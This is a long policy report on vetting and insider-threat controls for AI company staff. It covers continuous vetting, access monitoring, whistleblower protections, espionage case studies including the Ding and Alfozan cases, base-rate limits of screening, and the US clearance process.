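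People with higher clearances must report more. Someone with a Top Secret clearance must report a foreign bank account, a new foreign flatmate and a windfall of $10,000 or more. Everyone covered by the rules must also report certain warning signs in colleagues, including unexplained wealth, heavy drinking and refusal to follow security rules.

Database records and employees' own reports both have gaps. Records can reveal a trip that an employee concealed, but not a conversation in a hotel bar. Employees can report such conversations themselves, but someone who has agreed to spy won't report the ones that matter.

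### One alert from match to decision

Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor has a Top Secret clearance and makes three cash deposits of $20,000 in a month. Her bank reports them to the Treasury as suspicious, and the automated system matches the report to her name. DCSA first checks that the report is about her and contains information the government didn't already have.

The ODNI standards then require the agency responsible for her to evaluate the alert and decide whether it needs further investigation, which only an authorised investigation service may carry out. If the alert had pointed to an imminent and serious threat, the agency would have had to act at once.

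An investigator interviews the engineer. Federal law generally keeps banks' suspicious activity reports secret from the people they concern, so he asks general questions about her income and savings and requests her bank statements. She explains that she sold her late father's collection of old cars, and she shows him the sale papers.

An adjudicator weighs this under SEAD 4. The money has an innocent source, but she should have reported it herself and didn't. If her record is otherwise good, she would probably keep her clearance and get a reminder of the rules. If she couldn't explain the money, the agency could suspend her access while it investigated. If it decided to revoke her clearance, she would have the right to written reasons and an appeal. The agency records any change in her standing in a government-wide database and must also notify any other agency she works for.

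The standards require agencies to treat an employee's own report, or a tip from a personnel office, the same way as a database match. If the engineer had reported the car sale in advance, DCSA would have learned little from the bank's report.

### How many people are enrolled, and what it finds

By June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of the people the system is meant to cover, up from 72 per cent nine months earlier. People in national security jobs were already enrolled, and most of those still to be added are in public trust jobs, where enrolment doubled from 27 to 54 per cent over the same period. The council hopes to enrol nearly all of that group by the end of 2026, more than a year after its original target, and everyone else by September 2028. It rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting have limited the effect of that vetting.

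The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the second half of 2025 gives an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. With more than four million people enrolled, that is at least 45,000 alerts a quarter. A person has to review each one, and the follow-up has added to DCSA's caseload.

DCSA also estimates that it now learns of problem behaviour three years earlier than before for high-risk jobs and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These are large gains, but DCSA runs the system it is assessing. The figures don't measure how many alerts led to someone losing access, or how many spies never triggered one.

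At the same rate, an AI company with 5,000 staff would get about 57 alerts a quarter. Nearly all would concern ordinary problems such as debts and driving offences, and the company would need people who could tell these apart from the rare serious case.

### Rescreening without government databases

Without the government's data, a private company has to use the older method of repeating its checks periodically. Thiergart and colleagues set the interval at 18 months for SenL-1 and shorten it with each grade, to 13 months for SenL-5. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a job with a higher grade or whose conduct raises a concern.

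These intervals are far shorter than the government's old ones. If problems arise at random, a check every 18 months finds them after nine months on average, and a check every 13 months after six and a half, provided they appear in a record. The five-month difference between the intervals for the highest and lowest grades matters little. A custodian of the model weights could copy them in far less time than either interval, so the company has to rely more on monitoring activity on its systems.

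The draft scales this monitoring to the grade. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 the company runs periodic criminal checks and audits accounts, for instance to find access that staff no longer need. At SenL-5 it intensively monitors how custodians use the systems in their compartment. Thiergart and colleagues leave the techniques and the thresholds for action to their companion framework.

Access logs are the one kind of data where a company can have an advantage over the government's vetting service. The company can see which files each person opens, when they open them, and whether they copy them to a private account, and can compare this with the person's past behaviour or that of the team. Research staff are hard to judge this way because they open unfamiliar files as part of their work. A scientist who suddenly reads forty documents from another project may be preparing to leave the company with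 them, or may be following up a research idea. Logs of what staff ask internal AI tools, which are already useful for export control, also help with this monitoring.

### What staff agree to

Staff sign access agreements that set out the duties of their grade. Under the draft, the company reviews these agreements every year. Employees sign again at least once a year, and also when their grade changes, after each rescreening and whenever the terms change. Signing again reminds them of their duties and gives the company a regular occasion to ask what has changed in their lives.

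The limit on second jobs, which starts at SenL-3, matters because recruiters often begin by offering paid consulting, which looks harmless and gets the target used to taking money for information.

When staff at SenL-4 and above give notice of a trip, the company can lend them a clean laptop, warn them about likely approaches and ask on their return whether anything odd happened. In the hardened areas where SenL-5 custodians work, two authorised people must be present at all times.

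Reports of contacts and trips are only useful if someone reads them. An engineer who reports every dinner with a foreign friend and never gets a reply will soon stop reporting. The company should answer each report within a few days and tell staff which contacts to report, for example anyone who asks about unreleased work or offers money.

### Training staff to notice an approach

AI companies already train their staff to recognise spies who try to recruit them. According to Mint, before the October arrest OpenAI had presented employees with a scenario in which a spy keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about the employee's work.

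People familiar with the sessions said company leaders warned of outsiders who might offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce staff. In one story, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman, then a young man.

OpenAI also told staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to fit privacy screens so that people beside them on public transport couldn't read their work, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy had recruited the cleaners. It repeated the advice often, including on Slack. Employees at Anthropic and Google had received similar warnings.

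This measure is cheap and reaches careless and honest employees, who make up most of the workforce, but it does not deter anyone who has already decided to steal. In the playground story, the parent who realises what is happening also has to know whom to tell and expect to be thanked for speaking up.

### Colleagues, and staff in trouble

Colleagues often notice trouble before it appears in any record. They see that someone has started drinking at lunch, stopped talking to the team or begun asking about other people's projects. Many won't report it, because it feels like informing on a friend. They are more likely to speak up if the usual result is help, such as time off, counselling or a conversation with a manager who can fix a grievance.

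An employee who expects to lose access over a gambling debt will probably hide it, which exposes them to blackmail. SEAD 4 bars adjudicators from drawing a negative conclusion solely because someone has sought mental health counselling. Companies can copy this rule and extend the idea to debt by offering emergency loans and free financial advice, and by promising that anyone who comes forward early will keep their pay and job while the company decides what access they should have.

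The company can't promise employees that nothing will change if they report a problem. If a foreign government is threatening an employee's family, that employee may need to come off the most sensitive project for a while. If the company presents this as protection and gives the person interesting work in the meantime, others in the same position have less reason to stay silent.

### The insider-threat team

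Information about one employee is usually spread across several departments. Suppose a researcher was refused a promotion in March, started opening files at night in April, and came into the office on three Sundays in May. The personnel department knows about the promotion, information security about the files and physical security about the Sundays, and none of these facts is remarkable on its own.

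An insider-threat team puts such facts together. Since 2011 an executive order has required federal agencies that handle classified information to run an insider-threat programme. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the government's text and want the programme to coordinate staff from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources. Companies with facility clearances, which let them hold classified contracts, already have to name an insider-threat official. According to the Fort Meade Alliance, a senior manager appoints this official and may choose the company's security officer for the role, but the manager remains accountable for the facility and can't delegate that accountability.

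The team's lawyer may also know that the researcher filed a complaint in April that the company had skipped a safety test. In that case, the researcher may be reading files at night to find the evidence. The government's text warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns, and it calls for lawyers to be involved so that the monitoring stays within the law.

The draft calls for protective action when signs of risk emerge, including suspending the person's access. Someone must be able to do this at any hour, because an employee could finish a large download before a meeting could be held. A workable rule would let the security officer on duty suspend an account for up to three days. After that, a senior executive would have to confirm or lift the suspension after hearing from the legal and personnel staff. The employee would stay on full pay, learn the reason as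 far as the inquiry allows, and have a chance to answer. If the suspect is the head of security or a top executive, the decision should go to the board.

### When a whistleblower looks like a thief

An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing may behave much like a resentful employee preparing to sell secrets. Either may read documents outside their own project, copy some of them, quarrel with managers and contact a lawyer. Software that scores these behaviours can't distinguish between the two, and a company that dislikes criticism has an incentive not to try very hard to do so.

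Staff at AI companies disagree about whether their employers are acting safely. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, even though a security team would call this a leak.

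Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers, and that he had earlier received a warning after writing to the board about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't easily judge which account is right. Colleagues who can't tell either may keep their own concerns to themselves, and the company would then hear less about both security holes and safety problems.

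The law protects some disclosures. California employers may not retaliate against staff who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Since January 2026, the state has also required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and has protected those staff when they report catastrophic dangers. Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. A log entry showing that someone sent files to a law firm may therefore record a lawful act.

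Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the measures for level 2, well before they call for screening or behavioural monitoring. A 2012 presidential directive on clearances forbids officials from withdrawing someone's access in retaliation for a protected disclosure. A company could write the same rule into its access agreements and let employees who think it has been broken appeal to someone outside both the security team and their own management chain.

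The company should also keep its reporting channel on a system that the insider-threat team can't read. The team should not treat criticism of the company, in meetings or on internal chat, as a sign of risk, but it should treat bulk copying as one no matter who does it. Because investigators with access to everyone's messages could also be insider threats, the company should log each search they make of an employee's records for an auditor to review.

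These safeguards create two risks. A thief could file a complaint to gain protection, and a team that can't see the complaints may misread an honest person's downloads. The first risk is manageable because the protection covers only the act of complaining, so the company can still suspend someone for sending model weights to a private account. A lawyer who knows about both the complaints and the downloads can reduce the second risk by telling the team only what it needs to know.

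### When someone leaves

When an employee resigns, the company should check the previous few months of logs for unusual copying, because anyone who wants to take files has to do so before their account closes. It should do this for every leaver in the same grade, whatever their new employer or nationality. It then collects devices and badges, ends all access at an agreed hour and changes any shared passwords. In an exit interview, someone other than the employee's manager explains what remains confidential and asks why the employee is leaving. People often speak more freely at this point and may mention a grievance that remaining colleagues share.

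Agencies must end a person's continuous vetting when they stop working for the government, and a company likewise loses most of its grounds for checking someone who has left. The post-employment restrictions that SenL-5 staff accept only partly make up for this. California generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company there can forbid a former custodian to reveal its secrets but can't stop them from joining a rival. It can also take employees off sensitive work as soon as they resign and pay them through a long notice period, so that their knowledge is some months old when they start elsewhere.

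## What vetting has caught and what it has missed

Nobody has published a count of the thieves and spies that vetting has kept out of AI companies, so the best evidence comes from governments. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy during those years. When they began, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not. The status of the other nine is unknown.

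The study is better evidence of how trusted people go wrong than of how often they do. Its figures don't give a failure rate for vetting, because cleared people have the most secrets to pass on, so most spies would be cleared people even if vetting worked well. The study also leaves out people whom vetting turned away and spies who haven't been caught.

Some of the people involved would never come up for vetting. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Gwendolyn Myers, who worked in a bookshop and a bank, transcribed notes that her husband Kendall brought home from the State Department. The couple spied for Cuba for about 30 years.

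### When and why people turned

Few spies seem to have taken a job in order to spy. In Project Slammer, a US government study, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 espionage offenders, most of them in prison. According to Fischer's *Espionage*, an undated article for security staff, none had entered a position of trust intending to spy. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) also describes spies who hide such an intention when they are hired as the rarer kind. The Slammer interviewees had agreed to talk and may have preferred to present themselves as loyal people who had gone astray, so their accounts are suggestive evidence at best. Kendall Myers was an exception, having sought government work on the instructions of Cuban intelligence.

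About half of the people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, when most people are well into their careers. In the six months before they began spying, a third of the 209 people in her study reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 had started an affair. A crisis like this can easily develop between two periodic checks.

The table shows the main motive that her team assigned to each person.

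| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

"Divided loyalties" means the person put another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means a wish to please someone, such as a lover or a relative. Motives are hard to judge from press reports and court papers, and many spies had more than one.

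Coercion was not the main motive of any of the 141 people in the study who began spying from 1980 onwards, although adjudicators worry a great deal about relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. This weakens the case for treating family abroad as a serious risk in itself, but the study covers only American citizens, and a foreign service may not need to threaten an employee who already feels loyal to its country. Companies with many foreign staff can't assume the same proportions apply to them.

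The study seldom lists routine vetting as the way investigators caught a spy. In each period, surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection. Suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis appear only among the "other" methods. Agencies often conceal how they found someone, so vetting's true share could be higher.

Spies with professional help are also harder to stop. Fischer cites an earlier study of 117 cases, in which the authorities intercepted 44 per cent of volunteers before they could do damage but only 7 per cent of recruits. The volunteers often gave themselves away by telephoning or walking into an embassy that the FBI was watching.

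### Checks and warnings in government cases

The capture of Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained new recruits, is one of the clearer successes for a routine check. He began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result prompted the CIA and FBI to watch him and look into his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. By then he had been spying for more than two years and had given the Russians the names of all the trainees he had worked with.

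The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. He earned less than $70,000 a year but paid cash for a $540,000 house and drove a Jaguar. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, and Ames said his wife's family was rich. The CIA gave the financial inquiry little priority, and his polygraph results made his spending seem less urgent. Investigators didn't match his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official until 1992, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

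Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. A fellow student had recruited her, and Cuban officers had trained her in Cuba, where she learned how to take a polygraph. She travelled there on false passports, Herbig writes, so the trip appeared in no record that a background investigator might have searched. She later passed a polygraph. In 1996 a colleague told a security officer that he suspected her, but she admitted nothing in an interview and the officer dropped the matter. When the FBI arrested her in September 2001, she was the agency's leading analyst on Cuba.

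Disclosure forms also rely on the honesty of the person filling them out. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, had to report his contacts with foreign nationals. He reported his Chinese girlfriend, to whom he was passing classified information, but altered her name to look like a man's. Checking the name against another record, or asking him about this new friend, might have exposed the relationship.

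Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw the misconduct itself. Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had passed the investigation for a Top Secret clearance even though his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons. He posted classified documents in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he is serving a 15-year sentence. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified material and reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Supervisors told him to stop, but some of them withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction.

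Their reluctance is common. Herbig cites a 1994 poll in which half of the Americans surveyed said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and the other half said they would first ask the colleague to stop. She also cites a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared spies with employees who had sabotaged computer systems. In many cases, the organisation had ignored or failed to notice broken rules. Studies like this start with people who turned out to be guilty, so they can't show how many harmless employees break the same rules.

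### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres.

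Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. The prison term was longer than the standard range of zero to six months.

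Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, five entities in all according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so the sanctions don't restore the espionage finding. Subject to the appeal, the prosecution has proved that an engineer stole from his employer, but not that he was a Chinese agent.

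Prosecutors said that Ding was discussing a senior post at a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, by about June 2022, and that he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023. They said he did not tell Google about either, and that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

| Check | When it could have raised a flag | What it might have shown |
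|---|---|---|
| Background check at hiring | 2019 | Probably nothing, since the copying began three years later |
| Monitoring of file transfers | From May 2022 | Confidential files going to a private account |
| Declaration of outside work | From mid-2022 | The talks with Rongshu, if he had been honest |
| Notice of foreign travel | Late 2022 | A visit to China during which he called on Rongshu |
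| Search of company registers | 2023 | His role at Zhisuan, if the register named him |
| Comparison of badge and login records | 2023 | A badge in use in California while its owner was in China |
| Review of a leaver's activity | December 2023 | A large download shortly before he resigned |

According to the indictment, Google questioned him in December 2023 about a later upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The company searched his older activity only after it learned he had presented himself at a Beijing conference as the head of Zhisuan. By then, more than eighteen months had passed since the first upload. The most useful evidence was in Google's own systems throughout, and a deeper background check in 2019 could not have supplied it. A credit report would not have helped much either, because nothing prosecutors made public suggests he was in debt.

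### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026, remain unproven. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. The charge announced in October was not for espionage or stealing trade secrets, although prosecutors have since alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government.

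Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room around 30 September. Investigators think it had been there for two days. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room many times, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. He had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars, where the company's leaders were, and where meetings with outside partners took place. A chatbot account linked to his spouse contained questions about building and concealing a recorder.

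ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that security staff later found a second device in a bag he had left unattended. It is unclear whether either device recorded anything. According to Mesazhi's *SHBA, arrestohet një shtetas saudit*, OpenAI says its own investigation identified him, and that it then referred him to the FBI and dismissed him.

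If the allegations are true, OpenAI's 2025 hiring check had a limited chance of stopping him. A LinkedIn profile that appears to be his lists jobs at Meta and Microsoft and studies at Berkeley and MIT. If those entries are accurate, an ordinary check of his career would have raised no concern. OpenAI could have learned of any link he already had to the Saudi government only from him, a referee or a public source.

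The better opportunities to catch him came after he joined. A rule that flagged repeated questions about executives' whereabouts from someone who didn't work with them could have prompted a conversation before any device was in place. Door records might have shown that he was spending time in places where he had no reason to be. His employer couldn't normally have seen the spouse's account. Routine searches of sensitive rooms limit how long any device can stay hidden, and this one was in place for about two days, according to the prosecution's dates.

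OpenAI acted faster than Google did in its case, but a recorder is a physical object that someone can find. An employee who attended those meetings and repeated what was said from memory would have left nothing to find.

### Why most flags point to innocent people

Every warning sign in these cases also occurs among honest staff. People visit their families in China, stay late near meeting rooms and forget to declare a side project. When spies are very rare, even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

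The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. That is better than the research suggests a polygraph can achieve. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it catches eight and fails 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to avoid failing loyal employees, it fails only 39 of them, but eight of the ten spies pass.

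The same effect would appear at a hypothetical AI company with 5,000 staff, five of whom intend to steal from it. Suppose its vetting catches 80 per cent of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four of the five would-be thieves, along with about 250 of the 4,995 honest employees. Only four of the roughly 254 people flagged would intend to steal.

| Example | Caught | Missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
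|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, sensitive polygraph | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 staff, strict polygraph | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 staff at the invented company | 4 | 1 | About 250 | 1.6% |

A company that dismissed everyone who was flagged would lose more than sixty honest employees for each bad actor it removed. It would also miss one bad actor, whose clean result might make colleagues less careful.

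Five thieves among 5,000 is a guess, and probably too high. If there were only one, the check would have a four-in-five chance of catching that person and would still flag about 250 others. If there were none, every flag would be false, but the company could not tell.

Repeating the check adds to the problem. If errors are random, more than a fifth of honest staff will be falsely flagged at least once in five annual checks. If errors come from something lasting, such as relatives abroad or an old debt, the same people will face suspicion every year. Where the check counts foreign ties, those people will disproportionately be immigrants, which creates legal risks.

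The National Research Council measured the polygraph's accuracy using 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer and cover a whole career, so the council expected the test to be less accurate for screening. People can also learn to influence the results, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to teach their agents how. The council called the evidence on polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak" and judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening their employees.

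The Energy Department, whose laboratories had prompted the study, was still using the test six years later, when the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) set out options for Congress that ranged from expanding the screening programme to ending it. The law bars American AI companies from screening staff by polygraph, but the same arithmetic applies to the tools they can use, such as software that scores unusual behaviour.

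### What an imperfect check is still good for

Defenders of vetting reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which a count of catches doesn't include. Someone who expects a thorough check may not apply, and an employee who knows that the company logs file transfers may decide against copying anything. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably deterred some people and led others to confess, but it relied on field reports and indirect scientific evidence. The support is therefore weak, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the polygraph, and staff who learn that Ames passed it twice may worry about it less.

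Deterrence probably works best on people who act out of self-interest and have a lot to lose. A well-paid engineer tempted to take files to a new employer may reconsider if a colleague has just gone to prison for it. Deterrence works less well on someone who spies out of conviction. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba without payment and told the court at their sentencing that they shared the ideals of its revolution.

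False alarms also do much less harm if a flag leads only to a closer look. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way, and the council recommended treating a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also pointed out that doctors usually have a better second test, but that no such test exists to follow a polygraph. Many other flags can be checked against better evidence. For example, a sale contract may account for an unexplained payment, and a manager may be able to explain a large download in a minute.

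Suppose the invented company adds a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Applied to the 254 people with flags, it would leave about 16 flagged, three of them guilty. The chance that a flagged person is guilty rises from 1.6 per cent to about one in five, but two guilty people now escape. Real checks also tend to make the same mistakes, because a person with a complicated life looks odd in several records at once. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods but found no serious studies of how well it works in practice.

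Follow-up also takes time. If each of the 254 cases takes ten hours, one investigator would need well over a year to finish them. A team that falls behind may start closing cases without reading them. A slow inquiry can also let a spy keep working, as happened after the tip about Ames.

The strongest reply is that a company can combine vetting with other controls. Limits on access reduce what a thief who passes vetting can take, and a two-person rule means that the thief needs a partner. If the company picks two people at random from the 5,000, the chance that both are among the five bad actors is about one in 1.2 million. That figure no longer holds if people can choose their own partners. In Herbig's study, friends or relatives had brought in about four in ten of the recruited spies who began after 1990. A company should therefore choose the second person itself and vary the pairings.

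The evidence for such limits is better than the evidence for deterrence, but still indirect. The Carnegie Mellon comparison found that weak physical and electronic controls had made both spying and sabotage easier. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger without a clearance, walked out of a Washington transcription firm with secret papers he was supposed to destroy. Stricter handling rules would have stopped him without anyone having to judge his character. However, these lessons come from failures, and nobody has compared the organisations involved with similar ones that had strong controls and lost nothing.

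Access limits are weakest at protecting what people remember. Ten of the 62 people without clearances in Herbig's study relied on memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. An AI researcher who understands a training method can likewise disclose it from memory, without needing a second person's approval.

### The danger in the files themselves

Vetting also creates records worth stealing. In a theft disclosed in 2015, hackers took the records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a background investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed. American officials blamed China, whose government denied responsibility.

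A foreign intelligence service can use the stolen forms to learn who has access to secrets and what might persuade those people to share them. It can also use them to identify officers working under cover, since a diplomat whose name is missing from the diplomats' files may work for someone else. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. No public evidence shows how many people a foreign service has approached using the stolen records, and it may be impossible to tell.

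Part of the office's job was to judge whether people could protect secrets, but its own security was poor, and its inspector general had warned about this for years. The hackers got in with a contractor's login details, and the office had not required a second proof of identity that might have kept them out.

A company that adopts the private version of the government's form would build a smaller collection of the same kind. If each of 5,000 employees names twenty relatives, friends and referees, the files could cover 100,000 people who never applied to work there. The company can reduce the danger by collecting less from staff in less sensitive jobs, keeping the files off its main network and deleting the raw answers as soon as the law and the person's job allow. Often it needs to keep only the decision, the reasons and any conditions. Investigators who can open the files should be in the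 highest access grade, because one of them could gather in an afternoon the information a foreign recruiter would need.

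## How an AI company's staff can get government clearances

A security clearance includes checks of official records that private vetting lacks, but a company can't apply for one on its own. It first needs government work that involves classified information, then a sponsor, and then a clearance for the company itself, which includes a review of its foreign owners. It can put forward named employees only after the company is cleared.

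Some people at AI companies have already been through the clearance process in earlier careers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. These recruits lose their access to classified information when they leave the government. A new employer can usually have their eligibility reinstated within about two years of their departure, but only for a job that requires it.

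### The contract and the sponsor

The process normally starts with a contract, to which the agency attaches a security specification stating the level of classified information involved and where the company may handle it. A sponsor explains to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) why the company needs access. The sponsor is either the contracting agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance and wants the company as a subcontractor.

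The largest developers have a potential sponsor in the Defense Department, which in 2025 awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A start-up without a government customer has a harder time, because an agency may hesitate to choose a supplier that can't yet do classified work, and the supplier can't get a clearance until someone chooses it. A common solution is to work under a larger contractor.

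The Department of Homeland Security runs a narrower programme for critical infrastructure such as power and telecommunications. It can sponsor people at private companies to see classified threat warnings, even if their employer has no classified contract. They generally read the material on government premises. Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national security sprint called for faster clearances for key people in the AI industry for the same purpose. A company's head of security could then learn that a foreign intelligence service was targeting one of its researchers, but nobody would have vetted the researcher.

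### Clearing the company and reviewing its owners

For a facility clearance, DCSA confirms that the company exists under American law, has a record of honest dealing and isn't barred from government contracts. The company signs a security agreement. Its senior manager, security officer, insider-threat official and usually its board chair must get personal clearances at the company's level. Other directors don't need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. Only American citizens can hold clearances, so a company led by a foreign national may have to create a subsidiary with American managers for classified work.

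The ownership review checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company declares on a standard form whether foreigners own 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares, whether any directors are non-citizens, and whether it owes money abroad. It also declares whether one foreign customer supplies 5 per cent of its revenue, or all foreign customers together supply 30 per cent.

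A large AI company would probably answer yes to several of these questions. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said at the end of 2025 that it held about 11 per cent of OpenAI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so foreign funds can now buy them on the open market. A company with a facility clearance must report significant changes in ownership as they happen.

A company with a foreign investor can still be cleared. DCSA considers whether the investor could use its stake to reach classified information or disrupt classified work and, if so, agrees on a remedy with the company.

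| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | The board resolves to keep the investor away from classified information |
| Minority stake with a right to a board seat | A security control agreement, with cleared American directors overseeing the classified work |
| Effective ownership or control | A special security agreement with tighter limits, or the transfer of the owner's voting rights to cleared Americans |

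Many contractors put the classified work into a subsidiary with its own board, offices and network. This suits a company that makes aircraft parts for both airlines and the air force. At an AI company, the subsidiary may run a copy of the current model while the parent trains the next one, which can leave the company's most valuable asset outside the subsidiary's protections.

### The six steps for one employee

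The NISPOM, the federal rule for contractors, limits a company's clearance requests to the minimum number of people needed for the contract. It also forbids building up a pool of cleared staff for future use, so a company can't use one small contract to vet its whole workforce.

Suppose the engineer in the invented case, the naturalised citizen with debts and a brother at a state-owned telephone company, is going to join a classified project. According to Walsh and colleagues, the process starts with sponsorship for the clearance and a job offer conditional on vetting, which in her case would be a reassignment.

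In the second step, the applicant completes the SF-86 questionnaire and gives her fingerprints. The investigation can't begin until her fingerprints have been processed. The company's security officer may check that the form is complete, but the NISPOM bars the company from using her answers for anything else. If the company wants the same facts for its own vetting file, it has to ask her again, and only as far as California law allows.

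The third step is an initial screening. Officials check the engineer's identity, citizenship and credit, and search federal financial and law enforcement databases. If they find nothing worrying, some agencies grant an interim clearance so that she can start. The agency can withdraw it at any time, and failing to get one doesn't count against an applicant later. An interim Secret clearance doesn't give access to intelligence compartments or nuclear weapons data. The engineer has overdue accounts and a brother in a sensitive job, so she would probably have to do unclassified work while she waits.

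An investigator then checks her history, interviews her and talks to people who know her. Unlike the company's interviewer, he can compare her account of her travel with official records and ask other agencies about her brother's employer.

In the fifth step, an adjudicator applies SEAD 4 to decide whether to grant the clearance. Some agencies add their own conditions, such as a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. If the Defense Department intends to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, it sends her a statement of reasons. She can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she can produce her repayment records and question witnesses. The losing side can take the case to an appeal board. Her employer isn't a party and normally learns only the result. The employer may withdraw the job before the appeal ends, because holding a clearance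 can be a condition of employment.

If she succeeds, she signs a lifelong non-disclosure agreement and enters continuous vetting, the sixth step. The company must end her access when her work no longer requires it.

### Three departments and their different checks

AI companies mostly deal with three parts of the government, which issue clearances under different rules.

| | Defense Department | Energy Department | Intelligence agencies |
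|---|---|---|---|
| Main clearances | Secret and Top Secret | L and Q, roughly equivalent to Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret with access to SCI |
| What they add | Access to military information | Access to nuclear weapons data | Access to intelligence sources and methods |
| Usual investigator | DCSA | DCSA | DCSA or the agency's own staff |
| Common extra checks | Few for most jobs | Drug test | Polygraph and psychological assessment |
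| Appeal for a contractor's employee | Administrative judge, then appeal board | Administrative judge, then appeal panel | Review within the agency |

A 2018 directive requires agencies to accept one another's clearances at the same or a higher level. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department shouldn't need a new investigation to work on an Energy Department contract, though the Energy Department still has to issue its own authorisation. An agency may reject another's clearance if it is interim, was granted with a condition or waiver, or rests on an investigation that is too old, or if worrying new information has appeared.

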